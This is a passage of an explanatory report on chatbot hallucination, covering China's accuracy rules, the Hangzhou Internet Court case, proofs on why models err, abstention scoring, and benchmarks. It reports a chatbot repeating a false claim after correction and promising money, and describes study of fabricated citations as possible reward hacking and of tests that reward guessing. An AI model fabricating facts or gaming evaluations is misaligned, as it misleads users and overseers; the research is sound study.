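The list of 31 risks includes gross inaccuracy, but only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information, psychological counselling and financial information. For these services, a grossly inaccurate answer counts against the 90% pass mark. The test is still weak, because only 20 of the minimum 2,000 questions in the test bank need to concern gross inaccuracy. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of the minimum size could include only about ten of them. A medical chatbot could get all ten badly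 wrong and lose only one of the ten percentage points it is allowed to lose. A careful assessor would add more medical questions, but the standard does not require it.

CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. The accuracy requirement would be among the easier to satisfy, since companies can meet it largely with documents.

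### The Hangzhou chatbot case

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes, was the first Chinese court to rule on a claim over a chatbot's hallucination. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the provincial legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao.

A user surnamed Liang registered with a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June, Liang asked it about applying to a university, and it gave wrong information about a campus. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports that the chatbot invented the campus, but City News Service reports that it gave the wrong location for a main campus and that Liang was asking on behalf of a sibling.

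Liang objected, but the chatbot repeated the claim and offered to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. When Liang showed it admissions information from the university's website, the chatbot said it had been wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company behind the chatbot.

The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed. As of February 2026, the court had published a summary but not the judgment, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons.

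The court first considered the chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan. An AI system is not a person in Chinese civil law, so it cannot make a binding promise or act as the company's agent. The company might still have been bound if it had used the chatbot to communicate an offer, or had shown it was willing to be bound by whatever the chatbot wrote, but the court found no evidence of either. The court also found that Liang could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise, given general attitudes and business practice.

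#### Why the court called the chatbot a service

The second issue mattered more for accuracy. Under Chinese law, the maker of a defective product can be liable without being at fault. For most other harms, including those caused by services, the claimant has to show fault. Product liability would have placed the provider under something close to a duty of result, at least for errors that cause damage.

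The court gave four reasons for choosing the fault rule. A general chatbot has no specific purpose and no workable quality standard. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous. Its provider has too little ability to foresee and control its answers. Finally, liability without fault could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The first of these reasons is questionable, because researchers do measure how often chatbots are right. There is no agreed minimum accuracy rate, but a regulator could set one. The second reason depends on how people use the chatbot, since a wrong dose of medicine can be dangerous while a wrong campus rarely is.

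#### The three-part duty of care

To decide whether the company was at fault, the court set out three duties:

- **Illegal content.** Providers must strictly review output for harmful and illegal material.
- **Notice of limits.** Providers must tell users prominently that answers may be inaccurate, and give specific warnings at the right moment when a question involves someone's safety or property.
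- **Reliability.** Providers must use the technical measures that are usual in the industry to improve accuracy. One example is retrieval, where the chatbot looks up documents and bases its answer on them.

Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao that the judgment imposes a duty of result for illegal content, so a provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot generates any. For accuracy, on Cheng's reading, the provider has only a duty of means. It must take reasonable measures, and what is reasonable depends on factors such as the state of the technology and the likely effect of the content. CTILS reports that the court based this on the "effective measures" clause in the Interim Measures. The court thought the provider could not technically check every answer for accuracy, because users can ask a general chatbot about anything.

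The company met every duty relevant to the case. It had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval and other safeguards. The court also considered that the model had completed the state's required security filings and assessments. The new national standard took effect only after Liang's conversation, but later defendants may be able to rely on assessments that examined accuracy only on paper.

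The industry-standard test is lenient because, according to CTILS, a service only has to be as reliable as the market average. A mistake that most chatbots make would therefore rarely count against a provider. The standard will rise as the technology improves, but it does not require any company to do better than its competitors. Liang would have had a stronger argument under the negligence standard of Evans and colleagues, which applies to each answer, because a system that could search the web could feasibly have found the right campus on the university's website. The court instead looked at the company's measures as a whole, even though the chatbot had repeated the error after Liang corrected it.

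#### Why Liang lost, and what remains open

Liang would probably have lost under a stricter rule as well, because a claimant usually has to prove damage and causation even where fault is irrelevant. Liang claimed for a missed chance to apply and for the cost of checking the information and bringing the claim, but gave no valid evidence of any of these losses. The court also found that the false information had not materially affected the decision about where to apply, so there was no causal link.

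The type of loss also mattered, because Liang claimed a purely financial loss rather than harm to property, health or reputation. The court held that such a loss does not by itself show that the conduct was unlawful, so the claimant must prove that the provider breached a duty of care. A person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime is in a better position. In a decision reported in June 2026, a Nanjing appeal court held a provider liable for false statements that damaged someone's reputation, although it did not impose strict liability, according to MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026).

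The Hangzhou court would require more advanced technical measures and special safety precautions in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship. The published accounts do not specify them. It is also unclear when a general chatbot counts as operating in one of these fields, since people ask the same chatbot about universities and chest pains. CTILS adds that the case does not settle what providers owe to children, older people and people with mental health problems if a hallucination leads to injury or death.

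China's highest court has since endorsed the general approach. In March 2026, its annual report to parliament cited an unnamed case in which a developer had taken due care and its error had caused no actual harm, the South China Morning Post reported. The description fits Liang's case. In September, the Supreme People's Court's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), an opinion on AI disputes, made liability for harm caused by AI depend on fault unless a law provides otherwise. Judges should consider the setting, the risks, the company's measures and what was technically possible. The opinion has separate rules for AI products, so the Hangzhou court's classification of a chatbot as a service will not cover every AI system.

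Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the opinion creates no new law but has considerable practical authority. The court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily, was careful not to present the opinion as immunity for AI companies. Its article *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) reports that senior judges insisted companies should not profit from AI without bearing responsibility for it.

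### Why the CAC retreated

The 2023 change of wording has two common explanations. One is that nobody could have complied with the draft, because no developer could guarantee accurate output (the next section covers the technical limits). The other is that the government put the growth of its AI industry first.

The technical explanation has good support. Sun and Zeng think the final wording recognises how hard it is to build these models, and the Hangzhou court later gave technical feasibility as a reason for not requiring perfect accuracy. Cheng notes that current methods cannot eliminate hallucinations. The technical explanation also shows why the CAC changed the form of the accuracy duty instead of deleting the clause, which officials could have done if they had only wanted to help companies.

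But technical limits cannot explain the other concessions. The CAC also removed the fines, exempted services that are not offered to the public, and dropped a specific duty to make users register under their real names. It added three articles that promote innovation. The ministries for science and industry and the national planning commission, which all have an interest in developing AI, co-signed the final rules. MERICS concludes that the CAC had to back down, and connects this to competition with the United States, which had restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022.

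Technical difficulty led the government to relax the rule on accuracy but not the rule on forbidden content, which is the best evidence that its priorities also mattered. A developer cannot guarantee that a language model will always give correct dates, or that it will never produce a banned political statement. The national standard implicitly accepts the risk of banned content, since it lets a model fail on up to 10% of test questions. Yet the Interim Measures still prohibit such content outright, and Cheng reads the Hangzhou judgment as meaning that a provider is at fault whenever it appears.

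The two explanations are therefore compatible. Perfect accuracy was out of reach, so enforcing the draft would have been very expensive for an industry the government wanted to grow. The government was unwilling to impose that cost for the sake of accuracy, but it was more willing to do so for political control.

### Accuracy and censorship

The same article of the draft required content to be "true and accurate" and to reflect the "Socialist Core Values". The CAC, which would have enforced both requirements, also runs much of China's online censorship. A company ordered to correct a "false" statement about a political protest could hardly have relied on the CAC to judge the matter neutrally.

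The national standard raises the same worry in a milder form, because "mainstream perception" is not the same as truth. The two coincide on the boiling point of water, but the mainstream view of a disputed event in recent Chinese history may be the only one that people can publish. The standard also requires tests of whether chatbots will answer questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as geography and health. A chatbot may refuse at most 5% of these questions. Harming the national image counts as forbidden content, so if an accurate answer would do that, the provider has a strong incentive to make the chatbot give an inaccurate one.

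Enforcement figures do not show how often this happens. Xinhua reported in September 2026 that a campaign against the misuse of AI had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Its targets included false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and material harmful to children. The total does not show how many items the authorities removed as false, or whether those items were false. Part of the campaign addressed ordinary harms, such as accounts that used cloned faces and voices to pose as public figures. MERICS warns against treating censorship as the only motive for China's AI rules, which also respond to problems such as scams and AI-generated drug prescriptions.

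The relaxed accuracy clause adds fairly little to the state's power to censor, because the CAC kept its separate and much stricter rules against political content. A rule like the draft's is more dangerous because it would let officials punish any statement they considered untrue without having to show that it was harmful.

Liang's case raised none of these problems. The university's website settled where the campus was, and the state had no stake in the answer.

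## Whether a language model can be built to state only facts

The Hangzhou Internet Court excused the provider of Liang's chatbot partly because it thought nobody could check every answer a general chatbot gives. Mathematical work on language models partly supports the court. Proofs show that a newly trained model will make some errors and that no program can answer every question correctly. But a chatbot can decline to answer, so these proofs don't support the common conclusion that every chatbot must hallucinate.

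*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces false answers to two stages of development. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a "base model". Post-training then makes it more useful and accurate before its release as a chatbot. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in the argument because the paper puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses.

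### Why a base model makes errors

It is usually easier to recognise a correct answer than to produce one. A student who cannot recall the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas may still pick 1494 from a list. Kalai and colleagues turn this idea into a theorem by using a text generator as a checker:

1. Take all plausible texts and divide them into valid texts (V) and errors (E). A text that contains any falsehood is an error, while "I don't know" is valid.
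2. Make a test in which half the items come from the same source as the training text, which the authors assume to be free of errors. The other half are errors picked at random.
3. Use the model to mark the test. The model gives every text a probability, and a text counts as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors.
4. Compare the share of items marked wrongly with the share of errors in the text that the model generates.

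The theorem links the two shares:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- **err_iiv** is the share of test items that the model marks wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is usually tiny, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
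- **δ** measures poor calibration. Take all the texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. δ is the gap between their total probability under the model and their total probability in the source of the training text.

The factor of 2 comes from the design of the test. Each false text the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E| in the model's own output but only 1/(2|E|) in the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The model rejects a true text when it generates that text too rarely. If the model is well calibrated, the missing probability must go to other low-probability texts, and nearly all of those are false.

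The smallest example is one person's birthday, which the training text does not mention. Leaving "I don't know" aside, there is one true date and there are 364 false ones. With no information about the birthday, the model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it rejects every date, including the right one. It gets the false half of the test right and the true half wrong, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

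The theorem applies to base models of any design, including those that do not predict one word at a time. It assumes error-free training text and a finite set of plausible texts. A version that covers prompts also assumes that users ask the kinds of question found in training. The authors expect real error rates to be higher where the training text contains mistakes or users ask other kinds of question.

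The result is informative only if δ is small. Pretraining tends to make it small, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training can increase δ. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before its developers applied reinforcement learning (training by reward), and less so afterwards. If δ is large, the theorem may no longer imply that the model must make errors.

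### The singleton rate

Language models make the most errors where there is no pattern to learn. Spelling follows rules, so models rarely misspell words, but a person's name doesn't reveal their birthday. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues estimate that a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the singleton rate, which is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

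Facts that appear only once in the training text matter, even though a model could memorise them, because they indicate how many facts the text left out. This method of estimation goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about a fifth of any further statements will concern people whose birthday has not appeared at all, and the model can only guess those birthdays.

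The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections from the singleton rate (sr):

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples and |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays. If the training text contains 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the singleton rate is 20%. The second term subtracts 0.5 percentage points and the third subtracts 1.5, so a well-calibrated base model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the minimum error rate falls below 8%. The rule of thumb therefore works best for very large samples, which developers use.

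Later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the relationship, according to a revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

The singleton rate does not explain every error. Many texts give the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas, so the singleton rate gives no reason to expect a model to answer 1498, which is wrong. Such an error might come from a mistake in the training text or from a weakness in the model. As an example of a weakness, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, probably because it reads words in chunks instead of letters. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out before answering and correctly counts one.

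Invented references fit the theory less well. Most published works appear in many places, such as CVs, library catalogues and other papers, so few should be singletons. Yet references are a well-known source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. This is plausible, but their singleton theorem does not predict it.

### Why tests reward guessing

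Post-training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give it less credit than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of a model asked for a birthday it does not know. If the model guesses 10 September, it has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point, whereas "I don't know" earns nothing. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable model that admits when it is unsure.

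This proves that guessing raises a model's average score under such scoring, but not that the scoring made today's chatbots guess. Proving that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them.

The proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score from answering is

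c − (1 − c)L

The examiner wants answering to be worthwhile only when c is above some threshold t. At c = t, answering and abstaining should therefore be worth the same, so t − (1 − t)L = 0. Solving for L gives the penalty:

L = t/(1 − t)

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
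| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, a model that is 60% sure should answer. At 0.75, it should abstain, because it would lose 0.6 points on average, but a model that is 80% sure should still answer. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2.)

Some school exams have long used penalties like these. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that the model can adjust to it. In early 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

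Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's score. Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 0.71 to 0.61, for example. A developer who looked only at the score would have rejected the safeguard. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four scores. But stating the penalty was not enough on its own. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

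### Questions no program can answer

Kalai and colleagues' theorem concerns how developers train models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues separately that hallucination is mathematically inevitable because of limits on what any computer program can do.

One of their proofs uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory. It numbers all possible models and questions, then defines a set of "true" answers so that the true answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the true answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. The proof is valid, but its "true" answers are defined specifically to make every model wrong, and there is no reason to think that real facts, such as the dates of treaties, follow that pattern. The proof also counts any output other than the designated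 answer as a hallucination, even "I don't know".

Another proof uses the real problem of deciding whether a computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide this correctly in every case. Mohsin and colleagues show that a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only a finite number of times, someone could list the right answers for those cases in a table, and the model and table together would solve the problem Turing proved unsolvable.

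This proof is relevant to programmers, who ask chatbots whether a loop will end, but it allows the model only two outputs, yes and no. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, adds a third, "abstain", and counts only a wrong yes or no as a hallucination. A system that always abstains then never hallucinates, but it is still unsettled how many questions an error-free system can answer.

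Imamura shows that an error-free system must still abstain on some mathematical questions that have provable answers. For a theory that includes ordinary arithmetic, no program that always finishes can output yes for every statement that can be proved from the axioms and no for every statement that can be disproved from them. This limit does not apply to simpler theories, such as arithmetic with addition only, or to a fixed list of historical dates, which a program can look up.

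### Why a chatbot need not hallucinate

Kalai and colleagues give a simple counterexample to the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A developer could combine a calculator with a database of checked questions and answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and have the system reply "I don't know" to everything else. This system would never state a falsehood. OpenAI concludes more generally that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain".

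The counterexample refutes the mathematical claim, but few people would choose such a system over a general chatbot. A general chatbot has to estimate for itself when it is likely to be wrong, and even accurate estimates do not bring the error rate to zero. A perfectly calibrated model that answers only when its confidence is at least 90% may still get up to one answer in ten wrong. To rule out errors, it would have to answer only when its confidence is 100%.

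Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, extend an earlier version of the theory, and their result might seem to contradict OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues' theorem implies that an error-free model must be poorly calibrated. Das and Srivastava ask whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid hallucination, and find that it isn't. Hallucination depends on "innovation", the probability that the model produces a statement that was not in its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because the framework treats everything in the training data as true, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, because most unseen statements are false and the model cannot distinguish the true ones. They also show that more training data alone does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps innovating.

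Their result is compatible with abstention, because a model that only repeats statements from its training data, or says "I don't know" in words that appear there, makes no new statements. The result also assumes that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data and there is good reason to trust the answer.

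### What abstention costs

Kalai and colleagues compared how one model, GPT-5-mini, answered the SimpleQA questions under different instructions. These questions are about obscure facts, such as the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president.

| GPT-5-mini's answers | Asked normally | Told to make its best guess |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% |
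| No answer | 63.2% | 1.5% |

Abstaining reduced the model's correct answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56 points. Only about one in ten of the extra guesses was right, so even a small penalty for errors would make abstaining the better policy. But a user who asked these questions would have received no answer almost two-thirds of the time. This would happen less often with everyday questions, which the model knows more about.

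Users may not want a chatbot that abstains this often. Imamura cites experiments in which many people preferred a confident falsehood to an admission of ignorance. A provider whose chatbot abstains more than its rivals' could therefore lose customers, even if its answers are more reliable. A legal duty that applied to all providers could reduce this disadvantage.

In a narrow task, letting a model decline to answer can work very well. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) tested 57 models on invented species of microbe and allowed them to reply "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92%, depending on the model. The best result shows that a model can recognise almost every invented name, though a model that replied "NA" to every question would have given no false answers at all.

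### Fake citations: missing knowledge or an incentive to guess?

A model that invents references only because it does not know the real ones needs more knowledge or better search tools. If training also encourages invention, developers could reduce it by changing what they reward. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate these explanations. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a measure while failing at what it is supposed to measure, for example by supplying references that look right but do not exist. Naboulsi pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting any data.

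The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but rarely cited works, and a third had no correct citation because the work in question did not exist. Twelve versions of openly available models answered every question. They came from three families, each with a base model and three later stages of post-training. Each version received every question with four different prompts:

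- the question alone;
- a request for at least two citations;
- a statement that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation;
- a request for a long answer that did not mention citations.

This produced 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases, then had a language model with web search re-examine any the databases had not confirmed. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one false citation.

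Naboulsi predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where a real answer exists but the model probably does not know it. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% of answers for base models to 56.7% after the final stage of post-training. But it rose by a similar amount on questions about well-known works, so the prediction failed. With twelve model versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Naboulsi then added three more versions, which raised the chance to 83%, and again did not find the effect.

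This failure barely weakens Kalai and colleagues' account. They argue that a model has a reason to guess whenever it is unsure, whether a work is obscure or nonexistent, so they would not necessarily expect fabrication to concentrate on obscure works.

The prompts had a much clearer effect. When Naboulsi asked for citations, fabrication by post-trained models rose from 34% to 74% of answers. When the prompt asked for a long answer, the figure was about 45%, so length alone does not explain the rise. Missing knowledge cannot be the whole explanation either, because each model stayed the same and only the prompt changed.

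This still does not show that rewards in training caused the behaviour. Post-trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that obeys a request for two citations without knowing any will invent them. Naboulsi acknowledges this alternative explanation and says that ruling it out would require changing the reward during training. More citations also mean more chances for one to be false, which accounts for part of the increase.

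Base models rarely cite anything, which weakens the comparison with them. One gave a citation in only 5% of its answers, compared with 76% for the finished version. Three of the original base models fabricated less when asked for citations, but a fourth, added later, fabricated more. One person did all the checking by hand. The study also covered only open models of moderate size, so its results may not hold for the leading commercial chatbots.

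In another experiment, Naboulsi built a simple program to imitate an evaluator who looks at the form of citations without checking that they exist. It scored the finished model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this gap almost disappeared. A developer who rewarded answers for having more sources would therefore tend to favour the models that fabricate more.

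### Which duties are impossible and which are costly

No provider could comply with a duty to answer every question correctly. Some questions cannot be answered by any program, and others, such as when a person was born if nobody recorded the date, have an answer that nobody can find.

A provider could, however, obey a ban on false statements by having the chatbot stay silent or answer only from a checked list. The Chinese draft of April 2023 contained a duty of this kind. Complying would be extremely costly for the provider of a general chatbot, which would have to replace it with a much narrower product. Complying would be impossible if the law also required the chatbot to answer nearly every question and users asked many that it could not know the answer to. China's 5% limit on refusals does not make compliance impossible for general chatbots, because the national standard sets no maximum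 error rate for them.

A duty to abstain below a set level of confidence is feasible, but the drafter has to choose the threshold, and there is no mathematical way to decide what it should be. A threshold of 0.9 treats one wrong answer as cancelling out nine right ones, which may suit questions about medicine doses. A threshold of 0.5 would probably be enough for a pub quiz. A regulator could check compliance by setting several thresholds and comparing how often the model was right and wrong at each, but a single false answer would not prove a breach.

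A less burdensome law could require providers to use tests that penalise wrong answers, and to publish refusal rates alongside error rates so that people can see whether one has improved at the expense of the other.

A law could also require a chatbot to check that the works it cites exist. Naboulsi considers such checks a small burden compared with the alternative, but the study's results suggest they are not trivial. Database checks alone matched a human checker's judgments on only 46% of a small sample, and could neither confirm nor rule out 35% of all the citations. The law would have to specify whether a chatbot may show these unresolved references, since many are real works that the databases do not cover.

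## How false output is reduced and measured

Whether a provider has taken reasonable measures against false answers depends on which measures exist and how well they work. Developers mostly rely on retrieval, training, estimates of the model's uncertainty, and checks on a draft before the user sees it. Many chatbots combine these methods, but all of the methods leave some errors. Different tests can give very different error rates for the same model.

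### Retrieval with citations

If a student asks when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, a chatbot that uses retrieval first turns the question into a search query. A search engine returns pages, and the software adds the most relevant passages to the text that the model is continuing. The model then writes an answer with links to its sources. It is likely to produce "1494" because that date appears in those passages, so it depends less on what it learned in training.

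Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, work this way. Oumi, a company that sells tools for building and checking AI models, tested them for the *New York Times* using SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions that Kalai and colleagues also used. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that about 91% of the overviews written by Google's Gemini 3 contained the correct answer. In Kalai and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro got about 71% right, apparently without searching. The comparison is rough, because Google may use another version of Gemini 3 for its overviews and Oumi could assess only some of the questions, but it suggests that retrieval helps a great deal.

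Some errors remain because the page is wrong or out of date, or because the model misreads it. In other cases the page is accurate but doesn't support the claim. A chatbot might link to an encyclopedia article on the treaty and add that both kings attended the signing, which the article doesn't mention. In Oumi's test, only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported by their cited sources. Another 52% gave the right answer along with at least one unsupported claim.

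Retrieval also lets propagandists influence chatbots by publishing false pages for them to find. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes networks of pro-Kremlin sites, at least one of which has increased its output as propagandists use generative AI to write articles.

### Training a model to answer or abstain

Developers can also change the model itself. In one approach, the developer has the model answer questions with known answers many times each, then trains it to answer the ones it usually gets right and to say "I don't know" to the rest. Another approach is reinforcement learning that penalizes wrong answers in the way Kalai and colleagues recommend for tests.

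In 2026, OpenAI's models became much more likely to abstain when they could not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining in 92% of such cases, compared with 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The share of correct answers rose by 4 percentage points. The models could not search during the test, so retrieval cannot explain the improvement. But OpenAI probably changed many things between the two models, and the test does not show how much of the improvement came from training the model to abstain.

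Even after this improvement, when GPT-6 Astra could not give the right answer, it still gave a wrong one about half the time instead of abstaining. Too much training to abstain can also make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. A model that has learned to abstain on short quiz questions may not do so in a long report, where it makes dozens of claims and the user expects a finished text.

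### Estimating uncertainty

To estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong, developers can start with the model's own probabilities, but these depend on wording as well as facts. For example, "in 1494" and "the year was 1494" mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, but it may do so inaccurately.

A third method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The software groups answers that have the same meaning and calculates how widely they are spread, using a quantity called entropy:

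H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers are 1494, H is 0. If nine are 1494 and one is 1498, H is about 0.33. If the model gives five different years twice each, H is about 1.61. The system abstains when H is above a limit the developer sets.

Kalai and colleagues' very simple safeguard, having the model answer twice, reduced errors but also eliminated some correct answers.

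This method cannot detect errors that the model makes consistently. If the training text often repeats a superstition about broken mirrors, all ten answers may agree and be wrong. Generating ten answers also takes roughly ten times as much computing as generating one.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

A provider can also have software check the answer before the user sees it:

1. Split the draft into separate claims.
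2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It dates from that year" becomes "The Treaty of Tordesillas dates from 1494."
3. Find passages that bear on the claim, either in the cited sources or through a new search.
4. Have a second model decide whether the passages support the claim.
5. Delete, correct or flag the claims that fail.

Oumi built a checker of this kind, HallOumi++, and used it to find that the cited sources supported 67% of 4,876 claims in Google's overviews. Oumi checked finished overviews, but Google could run a similar checker on drafts. At the same rate, it would have to delete or flag about a third of all claims. Many of those may be true, because "unsupported" means only that the cited text doesn't contain the claim. Most of the unsupported claims came from overviews that had answered the question correctly.

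The checker can make mistakes too. Webb reports that people checked its judgments on a sample of 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives. The sample was small and included no inaccurate overviews.

Even a perfect checker of this kind would pass a false claim if the source contained the same mistake. It would also miss omissions. An answer about a painkiller could give the correct dose, with a good source, but leave out that the drug is dangerous with alcohol. On test questions about software, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol was more likely than its predecessor to omit key facts, a decline that a count of false claims would not show.

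### What the AA-Omniscience test measures

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind Artificial Analysis' figures. The test originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer. The models cannot use documents or tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident.

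Another model then marks the answers. One question asks for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the correct answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a reply that the tested model isn't certain as no attempt.

If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are:

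- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The term "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. It is the share of the questions *not answered correctly* on which the model guessed and was wrong. A rate of 59% therefore doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Two invented models, each given the same 100 questions, show how misleading the rate can be on its own:

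| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90 | 40 |
| Wrong | 6 | 12 |
| No answer | 4 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 6 of 10 = 60% | 12 of 60 = 20% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 6 of 96 = 6% | 12 of 52 = 23% |
| Net score | 84 | 28 |

Model A gives more than twice as many correct answers as Model B and half as many wrong ones, yet its hallucination rate is three times as high. It answers nearly every question on the test correctly, but when it can't, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of declining. Most users would be better off with Model A. Model B's low rate would matter more to someone who mainly asks questions that neither model can answer.

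The published results for autumn 2026 vary enormously. The effort setting in the table controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The two GPT figures date from 17 November. Those for Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published on 28 October. The firm's current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, adds the figure for Carbon at medium effort. The gap between Carbon's two figures suggests a legal limit would have to specify the effort setting as well as the model.

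The same page ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first for accuracy, at 79%, and GPT-6.2 Astra second, at 59%. Claude Fable 5.2's net score is 67, which implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly (79 minus 67). It failed to answer 21% correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 57% (12 divided by 21). Like Model A, the most accurate model on the test has one of the higher hallucination rates.

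A model can have a low rate without much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of only 8%, presumably because it declined most of the questions. But a model can also have broad knowledge and decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge, since Gemini 4 Carbon had the best overall result on the test in October.

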